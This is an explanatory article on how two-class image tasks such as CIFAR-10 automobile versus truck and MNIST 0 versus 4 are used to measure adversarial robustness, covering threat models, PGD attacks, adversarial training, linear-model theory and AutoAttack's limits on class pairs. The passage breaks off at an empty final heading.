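# Two-class image tasks as tests of adversarial robustness: CIFAR-10 automobile versus truck, MNIST 0 versus 4, and similar pairs

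## Two-class image tasks and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which can mislabel a picture they previously classified correctly after an attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps returning the right label under such changes.

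Researchers usually measure adversarial robustness on public image collections with ten or more classes. Many studies keep only two of those classes, such as automobile and truck, or handwritten 0 and 4. Small tasks need less computation and are easier to prove things about. The meaning of the resulting score depends on how the two classes were formed and on what the attacker may do to the images.

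### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and how to cut a pair from each

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grey square of 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel is a whole number from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink). The digits came from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and no writer appears in both the training set and the test set. The makers scaled every digit to fit the same box and centred it, so the images are unusually uniform.

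CIFAR-10 is messier than MNIST. It contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. With three colour channels, each image has 3,072 values, compared with 784 in MNIST. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" includes sedans, SUVs and similar vehicles, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. Automobile versus truck therefore leaves out the vehicles people would be most likely to disagree about how to label.

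The experimenter keeps only the images from two classes, relabels them (0 and 1, or −1 and +1) and trains a classifier on them. The CIFAR-10 automobile versus truck task has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, each set split evenly between the two classes.

The MNIST digits are not perfectly balanced. git-disl's *MNIST Dataset* lists 5,923 training and 980 test images of the digit 0, and 5,842 and 982 of the digit 4. So 0 versus 4 has 11,765 training images and 1,962 test images, and the imbalance between the two digits is small enough that it hardly matters. It can matter for other pairs. On 1 versus 5, for example, a model that always predicts 1 gets 56% of the test images right.

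### Three kinds of two-class task

Automobile versus truck is a *class pair*, or one-versus-one task, that uses only two of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Ten classes yield 45 such pairs, and some studies run all of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) breaks down results on several ten-class datasets by pair and also reports the ten-class scores.

Other papers use a single pair of classes, but the pair varies. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, used classes 0 and 1 of each dataset, which are the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST and airplane and automobile in CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (2025) also uses 0 versus 1 for MNIST, but its CIFAR-10 task is airplane versus truck (classes 0 and 9). It calls this task "CIFAR-2", although there is no standard two-class version of CIFAR-10.

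*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for ten-class CIFAR-10, with fixed rules and a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models for a single attack setting.

A *one-versus-rest* task sets one class against all the others merged. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, use the example of a classifier that decides only whether a picture contains a dog. In CIFAR-10, this task has 5,000 training images of dogs and 45,000 of everything else. A model that always answers "not a dog" is right on 90% of the test images, and no attack can change its answer. On a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, a model that always gives the same answer is right on 50%. The one-versus-rest boundary also has a different geometry, because it has to separate dogs from frogs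 and ships as well as from cats.

A *grouped* task keeps every class in the dataset but sorts the classes into two groups. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) proved results about networks with random weights, then checked whether trained networks behave similarly. For MNIST, they trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. For CIFAR-10, they put airplane, bird, deer, frog and ship in one group and automobile, cat, dog, horse and truck in the other.

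These groupings put automobile and truck in the same class, and also 0 and 4, since both are even. A network could solve either grouped task perfectly without being able to tell an automobile from a truck or a 0 from a 4. An attack that made an automobile look exactly like a truck to the network would not count as a success.

| Task | Kind | Training images on each side | Test images on each side |
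|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile v. truck | Class pair | 5,000 / 5,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 0 v. 4 | Class pair | 5,923 / 5,842 | 980 / 982 |
| Dog v. the other nine classes | One-versus-rest | 5,000 / 45,000 | 1,000 / 9,000 |
| Odd v. even digits | Grouped | 30,508 / 29,492 | 5,074 / 4,926 |
| Five v. five CIFAR-10 classes | Grouped | 25,000 / 25,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 |

"Binary CIFAR-10" could describe three of these rows, so a robustness figure with only that label attached is close to useless.

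### What the attacker may do

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count an altered version $x'$ of a natural image $x$ as adversarial if $x'$ is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. Papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original $x$ correctly. The attack happens after training, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it *evasion*, as opposed to *poisoning*, where the attacker tampers with the training.

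The number $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, and it means nothing until one says how to measure distance. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each pixel value. Two measures dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In an MNIST image with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Changing one pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms. The first change is therefore ten times smaller than the second under L∞ but almost three times larger under L2.

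Studies often write L∞ budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255, the usual one for ten-class CIFAR-10, lets the attacker move every value by up to eight of the original brightness steps. Whatever the budget, the definition assumes that no change within it alters what the picture shows, because otherwise the classifier would be right to change its answer.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs.

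Xue and colleagues had to use black-box attacks because they trained their classifiers on the "01 loss", which counts mistakes and so gives an attacker no gradient to follow. They trained a substitute network to imitate the target, attacked the substitute, and tried the resulting images on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating a defence on the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

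### Robust accuracy

Ordinary or *clean* accuracy is the share of untouched test images that a model gets right. *Robust accuracy* demands more of each image: the model must be right on it under every perturbation in the budget. For a classifier $f$ that returns a label,

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

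Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its true label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. The subscript $p$ is 2 or ∞, depending on the norm, and $\Pr$ stands for probability. In practice, the share of test images that meet the condition replaces the probability. *Robust error* is one minus robust accuracy.

Because "every $\delta$" includes $\delta = 0$, an image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation also counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of the 2,000 unperturbed automobile and truck test images, and perturbations within the budget can make it misclassify another 340. Its clean accuracy is 97% and its robust accuracy is 80%.

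Some studies instead report a distance, the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, as a mean or median over images. De Palma and colleagues did this for their grouped tasks. With this measure, experimenters don't have to choose a perturbation budget, but they need the full distribution of distances to calculate robust accuracy at a given budget.

The formula covers every perturbation in the budget, which is far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value for L∞, L2 and similar norms is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no fast general method is known. Researchers instead search for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image. If they find one, the model is certainly not robust on that image. If they find none, the model may be robust on it, or the search may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper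 bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Certification methods prove that the model is robust on some images, which gives a lower bound, often a very low one.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It relies on the model's *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on an image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the true class a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. The attacker wants the loss to go up. For an L∞ budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

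$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget around $x$. At step $t$ it computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss $L$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ onto the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations then moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original back to the edge of the budget. An implementation also keeps the values within the valid pixel range. For an L2 budget, the attacker rescales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs. After some number of steps, the attacker checks whether the predicted label has changed,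 and may start again from another random point.

To test how well this search works, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they tried, but it doesn't guarantee the same for others. Some defences distort the gradients without removing the adversarial examples, a failure known as *gradient masking*. PGD can then miss those examples, making the network look more robust than it is.

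### Adversarial training

The same search can serve the defender. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on the training images small. *Adversarial training* makes the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss for a fixed model. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss, written as the expectation $\mathbb{E}$.

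Neither part can be solved exactly for a neural network, so the training program alternates between them. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current model, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. The repeated attacks make this much slower than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach a robust accuracy of over 89% on ten-class MNIST and 46% on ten-class CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tested, which was a large advance at the time.

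The objective is an average loss, so it can improve without any change in robust accuracy, which depends only on how many images are misclassified. The two usually improve together, but a model can lower its worst-case loss on many images without correcting any misclassifications.

### Three questions a two-class result might answer

Suppose an adversarially trained network reaches 90% robust accuracy on automobile versus truck. The most modest reading is that, for this pair and at this perturbation budget, a classifier can correctly classify at least roughly 90% of these images. Even this reading assumes that the attack was strong enough.

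A two-class task can also be used to test whether one training method makes more robust models than another. The pair is then only a sample problem, and the result may not hold for other pairs. Xue and colleagues found that, on airplane versus automobile, a small network trained with the 01 loss lost 27% in accuracy under their black-box attack, while a comparable conventional network lost 83%. The advantage disappeared on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. To avoid relying on a single pair, Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, compared two methods over 135 two-class problems from three datasets, which matches the total number of class pairs in three ten-class datasets.

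A two-class score is weakest as evidence about ten-class models. An attacker of a ten-class model can push an automobile image towards any of nine wrong labels, and truck may not be the easiest to reach. The model also has to learn all ten classes with the same parameters. A score on automobile versus truck measures neither effect, so applying it to ten classes requires a separate argument or experiment.

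## Why studies reduce a dataset to two classes

The best reason to reduce a ten-class dataset to two classes is that researchers can derive the attacker's best move against the simplest two-class model by hand. Other reasons hold only for particular kinds of model. Researchers usually don't use two-class tasks to predict ten-class robustness, and they have often picked a pair simply because somebody else had used it.

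### An attack with an exact answer

A *linear classifier* multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant offset, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. For an image $x$, this total, or score, is $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the offset. The prediction is right when the score has the same sign as the true label $y$, which is +1 or −1, so the *margin*, $y(w\cdot x+b)$, is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one.

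An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image changes the margin by $y\,(w\cdot\delta)$. This is a sum of separate terms $y\,w_i\delta_i$, one for each pixel. Under an L∞ budget the pixels don't compete with each other, because each $\delta_i$ can take any value from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do. The attacker makes every term as negative as possible by choosing $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$. Each term then equals $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, which gives

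$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)\;=\;y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_i|w_i|$$

The classifier is robust on the image exactly when the right-hand side is positive. Checking this doesn't require searching for perturbations, so it can't miss one that changes the prediction. For an L2 budget, the attacker does best by moving the image along $w$, and $\|w\|_2$ replaces $\|w\|_1$ in the formula.

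Suppose a classifier has 784 weights, each of size 0.01, and an image has a margin of 1. Then $\|w\|_1$ is 7.84. At ε = 0.1, the attacker reduces the margin by 0.784 to 0.216, and the classifier still gets the image right. At ε = 0.15, the attacker reduces the margin by 1.176 to −0.176, and the classifier gets it wrong. The margin reaches zero at ε = 1/7.84, or about 0.128.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the margin typically shifts by about 0.028. The attack shifts it 28 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) includes a theorem predicting a large gap between random and adversarial robustness for linear classifiers, and an experiment on a pair of MNIST digits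 that confirmed the prediction.

The formula ignores the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Much of an MNIST image is blank background at exactly 0, where the attacker can only raise pixel values. The true damage is therefore somewhat smaller than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, but one can still compute it exactly, pixel by pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why adversarial examples exist. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under the *fast gradient sign method* with ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1. This attack takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's signs, which for a two-class linear model is the optimal perturbation derived above. The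 model failed because hundreds of small pixel changes, each matched to the sign of a weight, add up to a large change in the score. Adversarial examples can therefore occur without the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks, which earlier work had proposed as their cause.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from an undefended model attacked with a large budget, so it doesn't show how robust a 3 versus 7 classifier could be.

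The formula also simplifies adversarial training. Logistic regression minimizes the average of $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, so the trainer can put the worst-case margin in its place:

$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big)$$

(Goodfellow and colleagues' printed version also multiplies $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ by $y$, which is correct only for $y=+1$.) Without the inner maximization, the function is convex, so any minimum the trainer finds is a global minimum.

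In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) returned to 3 versus 7 and explained why. A linear classifier can separate the two digits almost perfectly, and the researchers knew in advance what a good one looks like. They subtracted the average 7 from the average 3 and used the difference as the weights. Without training, this classifier got 94.8% of the test images right, and 80.1% under the fast gradient attack at ε = 0.1.

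They then fine-tuned versions that stored the weights at different levels of numerical precision. The version with the highest clean accuracy, 97.0%, had 3-bit weights and adversarial training, but its accuracy fell to 18.8% under attack. An 8-bit version without adversarial training had 95.8% clean accuracy and 84.8% under attack. Because the attack is exact for these models, the gap reflects a real difference in robustness, at least for L∞ perturbations of that size. With neural networks, such a gap could also arise because the attack worked better on one model than on the other.

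An exact robustness test does not require two classes, though. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves one for linear models with any number of classes. Such a model has one weight vector $w_k$ per class and picks the class with the highest score. Its answer $k^\star$ survives every allowed perturbation if its score exceeds that of each other class $k$ by more than $\varepsilon\|w_{k^\star}-w_k\|_1$. Ten classes require nine comparisons instead of one, which adds little computation.

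Extra classes complicate training. Each rival class has its own best perturbation, and as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, one perturbation usually can't line up with all the weight vectors at once. The worst-case cross-entropy loss for ten classes therefore has no formula as simple as the one above. Even so, exactness is a much stronger reason to study a linear model than to limit it to two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model on all ten digits at the same budget, and its error was 99.9%.

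### Theorems about two clouds of points

Theorists also use two classes because the sign of a single number then determines the label, which makes proofs much shorter. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a two-class model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* to compare how many training examples robust and ordinary classifiers need.

Their model contains no images. A fair coin decides the label $y$, and then each example comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around one of two opposite points:

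$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^\star\|_2=\sqrt{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in an example, such as the pixel values in an image, and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in each value. The two classes form round clouds of points on either side of the origin. An average entry of $\theta^\star$ has a size of about 1, while $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With that much noise, any single value is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but it is easy to do with all $d$ values together.

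For ordinary accuracy, one training example is enough. Take $w=yx$, and with high probability the linear classifier makes at most 1% errors. Robust accuracy under an L∞ budget takes more. If the learner averages $n$ examples, so that $w=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, the robust error also stays below 1% once $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. (This covers budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. Below that range, one example still suffices.)

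Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method, including neural networks, does much better than averaging. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every method has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The margin formula roughly explains the $\sqrt d$. After averaging, the learned weights equal $\theta^\star$ plus noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ per weight. The signal contributes about $d$ to the margin. On a typical unperturbed example the noise mostly cancels out, but it also adds about $d\sigma/\sqrt n$ to $\|w\|_1$, and an attacker can reduce the margin by ε times that amount. The classifier withstands this if $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ is smaller than $d$, which means $n$ must be larger than $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma$ near $d^{1/4}$, that bound is $\varepsilon^2\sqrt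 d$.

The value of $\sqrt d$ is 28 for an MNIST image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so these values aren't enough to calculate how many images a real task needs.

A second model in the same paper imitates MNIST, whose pixels are mostly either black or white. Every value is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation with ε below 1 and needs only one example. As the model predicts, adding a rounding step to a network trained on real digits greatly reduced the number of training images it needed.

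Schmidt and colleagues ran their experiments on complete datasets. On ten-class CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on test images it reached 87% clean accuracy and only 47% robust accuracy. One would expect this pattern if robustness needs more data, although it doesn't show that real photographs are distributed like Gaussian clouds.

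Using only two classes is least limiting when the result is negative, as with a lower bound on the difficulty of robust learning. If robust learning is hard with two simple clouds of points, adding eight more classes is unlikely to make it easy, and the lower bound also applies to any more complicated distribution that can simulate the two clouds. Positive theorems are harder to extend, because a proof that a method is robust when there is one wrong label doesn't establish that it is robust when there are nine.

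Researchers can also test a theorem about two labels without discarding any images. De Palma and colleagues needed two labels for their theory, so they used the odd-versus-even task, which keeps all ten digits. One of their network designs averaged 99.4% test accuracy on it.

### Computing time

A pair of classes has a fifth of the images, so training should take roughly a fifth of the time. The timings that Yadav and colleagues report for Fashion-MNIST, a set of ten kinds of clothing in the same format as MNIST, mostly fit that estimate. They trained each model on a single graphics processor. The last column below gives the time for one pair multiplied by 45, the number of possible pairs among ten classes.

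| Model and training | One pair | All ten classes | All 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ordinary | 40 s | 240 s | 1,800 s |
| Small convolutional network, adversarial | 120 s | 720 s | 5,400 s |
| Fully connected network, adversarial | 300 s | 900 s | 13,500 s |
| Kernel logistic regression, ordinary | 5 s | 30 s | 225 s |
| Kernel logistic regression, adversarial | 900 s | 86,000 s | 40,500 s |

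The last row is the exception, at 15 minutes against about 24 hours. A *kernel machine* scores a new image by its similarity to each training image, with a learned weight for each one. To train it adversarially on two classes, Yadav and colleagues add a penalty of $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$ for each training image $x_i$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the score $f$. For a linear classifier, the gradient is $w$, so the penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For a kernel machine, the penalty is an approximation that works when ε is small, and the resulting problem is convex.

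With ten classes, the model has ten scores and the problem is no longer convex. A general solution has $nC(d+1)$ coefficients for $n$ images, $C$ classes and $d$ pixels, or 471 million for the full 60,000 images. Yadav and colleagues found a form with about 48 million. The set of functions of this form is not convex, so their program must repeatedly project its solution back into the set, and each projection is itself a hard problem. For one pair of classes, with 12,000 images, the convex version needs only 9.4 million coefficients and no projection.

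The 96-fold difference comes partly from this algorithm. The ten-class run made ten passes through the data with a projection at every step, while the two-class run made 500 small updates. A better method for many classes might remove much of the difference.

Saving compute time is a poor reason to use a pair when the neural network is small. Adversarial training on all ten classes took 12 minutes. Testing every pair is a sensible precaution, but adversarially training 45 convolutional networks takes 7.5 times as long as training one ten-class network. Yadav and colleagues took up to 2 minutes to attack a model on one pair and 15 to 30 minutes to attack a ten-class network, so 45 separate attacks could easily take longer. Saving time is a better reason to use a pair with large networks or in experiments that need hundreds of training runs.

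### Models that can barely manage ten classes

Some kinds of classifier are still too weak for the full dataset. A *quantum classifier* encodes the image in the state of a quantum circuit, passes it through layers of adjustable gates and reads the label from a measurement. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* tested such circuits in simulation on MNIST images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. A 20-layer circuit distinguished 0 from 1 with 99.86% accuracy. With the digits 0 to 3, accuracy was 90.40% at the same depth and only 92.18% at twice the depth. On Fashion-MNIST, going from two classes to four lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points at 20 layers.

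CIFAR-10 was harder still. The study used only the airplane and truck classes, and the experimenters first replaced the pixels with 576 numbers describing the directions of edges in the image. An 80-layer circuit then reached 83.05% accuracy, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. Accuracy on all ten classes would probably have been too low for an attack to reduce it much.

That makes two classes nearly necessary for this sort of research, but it also limits what readers can conclude from the results. The attacker in this study inserts extra gates into the circuit instead of altering pixels, so the attack's strength can't be expressed as a value of ε.

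The method of Steunou and colleagues does not require two classes, since they ran it on all ten MNIST digits. It first compresses each image to between 100 and 200 numbers, each a weighted sum of pixels. In their recommended sparse version, only about 5% of these weights are nonzero. A small neural network then classifies the compressed image. For CIFAR-10, they used only airplane and frog, in greyscale. They took this pair from a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, which examined a different kind of defence.

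The 01-loss classifiers of Xue and colleagues are built for two classes because their basic unit is a linear threshold with a yes-or-no output. This helps in adversarial training, since the best L2 attack on a linear unit is to move along its weight vector $w$, which is known even without a gradient. In each of 100 rounds, the program picks a random tenth of the training images, shifts each one along $w$ away from its predicted class, and retrains on the originals and the altered copies together. The final prediction is a vote of the 100 resulting models.

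### Which pairs, and who chose them

Some studies use two classes because the problem they model has only two. Researchers first studied adversarial inputs in spam filters and malware detectors, where an attacker disguises something malicious as something legitimate. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) applies this setup to pairs of handwritten digits, treating one digit as legitimate and the other as malicious. The experimenters set each classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of legitimate items and measured how many malicious ones it caught. Before any attack, every classifier caught nearly all of them. Because a detector only has to separate two classes, leaving out the other eight digits loses nothing. Still, handwritten digits are an odd stand-in for spam, and the study took its pairs from earlier work.

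Other researchers avoid choosing a single pair by testing them all. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports results for networks trained on each of the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs. The networks averaged 99.57% accuracy on their training images, but the attack succeeded on an average of 79.48% of test images, and on at least 69.82% for every pair.

| Pair | Study | How the study chose it |
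|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 v. 7 | Goodfellow and colleagues | As a simple example; no reason for these two digits |
| MNIST 3 v. 7 | Galloway and colleagues | Nearly linearly separable, with a good model known in advance |
| MNIST 1 v. 3 and 6 v. 7 | *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* | Followed an earlier study |
| MNIST 0 v. 1; CIFAR-10 airplane v. truck | *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* | Followed earlier quantum studies |
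| CIFAR-10 airplane v. automobile | *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* | First two classes in the list |
| MNIST 0 v. 1; CIFAR-10 airplane v. automobile | Xue and colleagues | Classes 0 and 1 of each dataset |
| CIFAR-10 airplane v. frog | Steunou and colleagues | Followed Li and colleagues |
| All 45 CIFAR-10 pairs | *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* | Ran every pair |
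| All 45 pairs in each of three MNIST-style datasets; five CIFAR-10 pairs | Yadav and colleagues | Ran every pair; drew the five at random |

Only Galloway and colleagues give a reason related to the two classes themselves. Most of the other single pairs follow precedent or label order, which is alphabetical in CIFAR-10. None of these studies singles out automobile versus truck or 0 versus 4. Automobile versus truck is among the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs, and 0 versus 4 is among the pairs that Yadav and colleagues used from QMNIST, an extended version of MNIST.

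Studies that use the same pair of classes often still can't be compared, which weakens precedent as a reason for choosing a pair. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* and Xue and colleagues both used airplane versus automobile, the first with 1,000 training images and the second with 10,000. If Schmidt and colleagues are right that robustness depends on the amount of data much more than ordinary accuracy does, the tenfold difference could matter more than the choice of method. The two 3 versus 7 studies use the same dataset, type of model and attack, but one reports results at ε = 0.25 and the other at ε = 0.1.

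## How attacks and accuracy scores behave with two classes

Two robust accuracies for the same class pair are comparable only if the attacks used to measure them were about equally strong. On ten-class CIFAR-10, researchers mostly solve this by running the same attack suite, AutoAttack. They can't run it unchanged on automobile versus truck, because one of its four attacks uses a formula that needs at least four classes. The scores also mean something different on a pair, because a model that ignores the image is right half the time.

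### Only one wrong label

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. On automobile versus truck, each image has only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal.

They also take the same steps. A neural network gives each class a score, called a *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest one. Write $z_y$ for the logit of the true class, $z_t$ for the logit of the other class, and $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives to the other class. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

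$$\mathrm{CE}=\log\!\big(1+e^{-(z_y-z_t)}\big),\qquad \nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=-\,p_t\,\nabla_x(z_y-z_t)$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the two logits. Since $p_t$ is positive and a PGD step does not depend on the gradient's overall size under either norm, a step to raise the loss makes the same change to every pixel as a step to narrow the gap.

With ten classes, the gradient is a weighted sum with a term for each of the nine wrong labels, as Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Those terms can point in different directions, which is a good reason to target the wrong labels one at a time. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so one run replaces nine, and the experimenter can use the time saved for restarts from other random points.

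### Why AutoAttack does not run on a pair

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. Its standard version runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where all earlier attacks failed.

| Attack | Method | On a class pair |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size, on the cross-entropy loss | Runs unchanged |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search on the DLR loss, for nine target labels | Undefined |
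| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, for nine target labels | Runs with one target |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients | Runs unchanged |

The step-size and restart rules in Auto-PGD (APGD) don't depend on the number of classes. The attack starts with steps of size 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best point found so far.

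The DLR loss, short for *difference of logits ratio*, does. Let $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}\ge\dots$ be the logits in decreasing order, and let $z_r$ be the highest logit among the wrong classes. The untargeted loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_r-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, so the loss becomes positive once the model is wrong. The denominator removes the effect of scale. If the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the true class has the 5, the DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the model's predictions nor the DLR loss, but the cross-entropy falls from about 0.14 to a value the computer rounds to zero, which leaves an attack on cross-entropy with no gradient to follow.

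With two classes, $z_{(3)}$ does not exist. Replacing it with $z_{(2)}$ makes the ratio exactly −1 or +1 everywhere, which is useless to an attack that follows gradients. No formula can avoid this if the loss must stay the same when a constant is added to both logits and when both are multiplied by a positive number. The first condition means the loss can depend only on the gap between the logits, and the second leaves only the sign of that gap. The sign shows whether the model is already wrong, but an attack also needs to know how to change the input to make it wrong.

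The targeted form, which the standard suite uses, requires a fourth class:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

If the true class ranks first and the target ranks third, the untargeted denominator would equal the gap between their logits, and the loss would stay at −1. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) also gives four classes as the minimum, which its face-recognition task just meets by sorting celebrities into four hair colours.

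Early versions of the AutoAttack code crashed with an obscure indexing error when run on two-class models. Later versions check the number of classes before the attacks start.

Dropping DLR would matter a good deal with ten classes. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, 48.53% with DLR, and 49.46% with the CW loss, which is the gap between the largest wrong logit and the true one.

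On a pair, the difference should be smaller, because cross-entropy and the CW loss give the same gradient direction when both are computed accurately. The CW gradient also has no factor $p_t$ that can shrink towards zero. APGD with the CW loss is therefore the natural replacement for the missing attack, although extreme rescaling of the logits could still defeat it.

### What studies run instead

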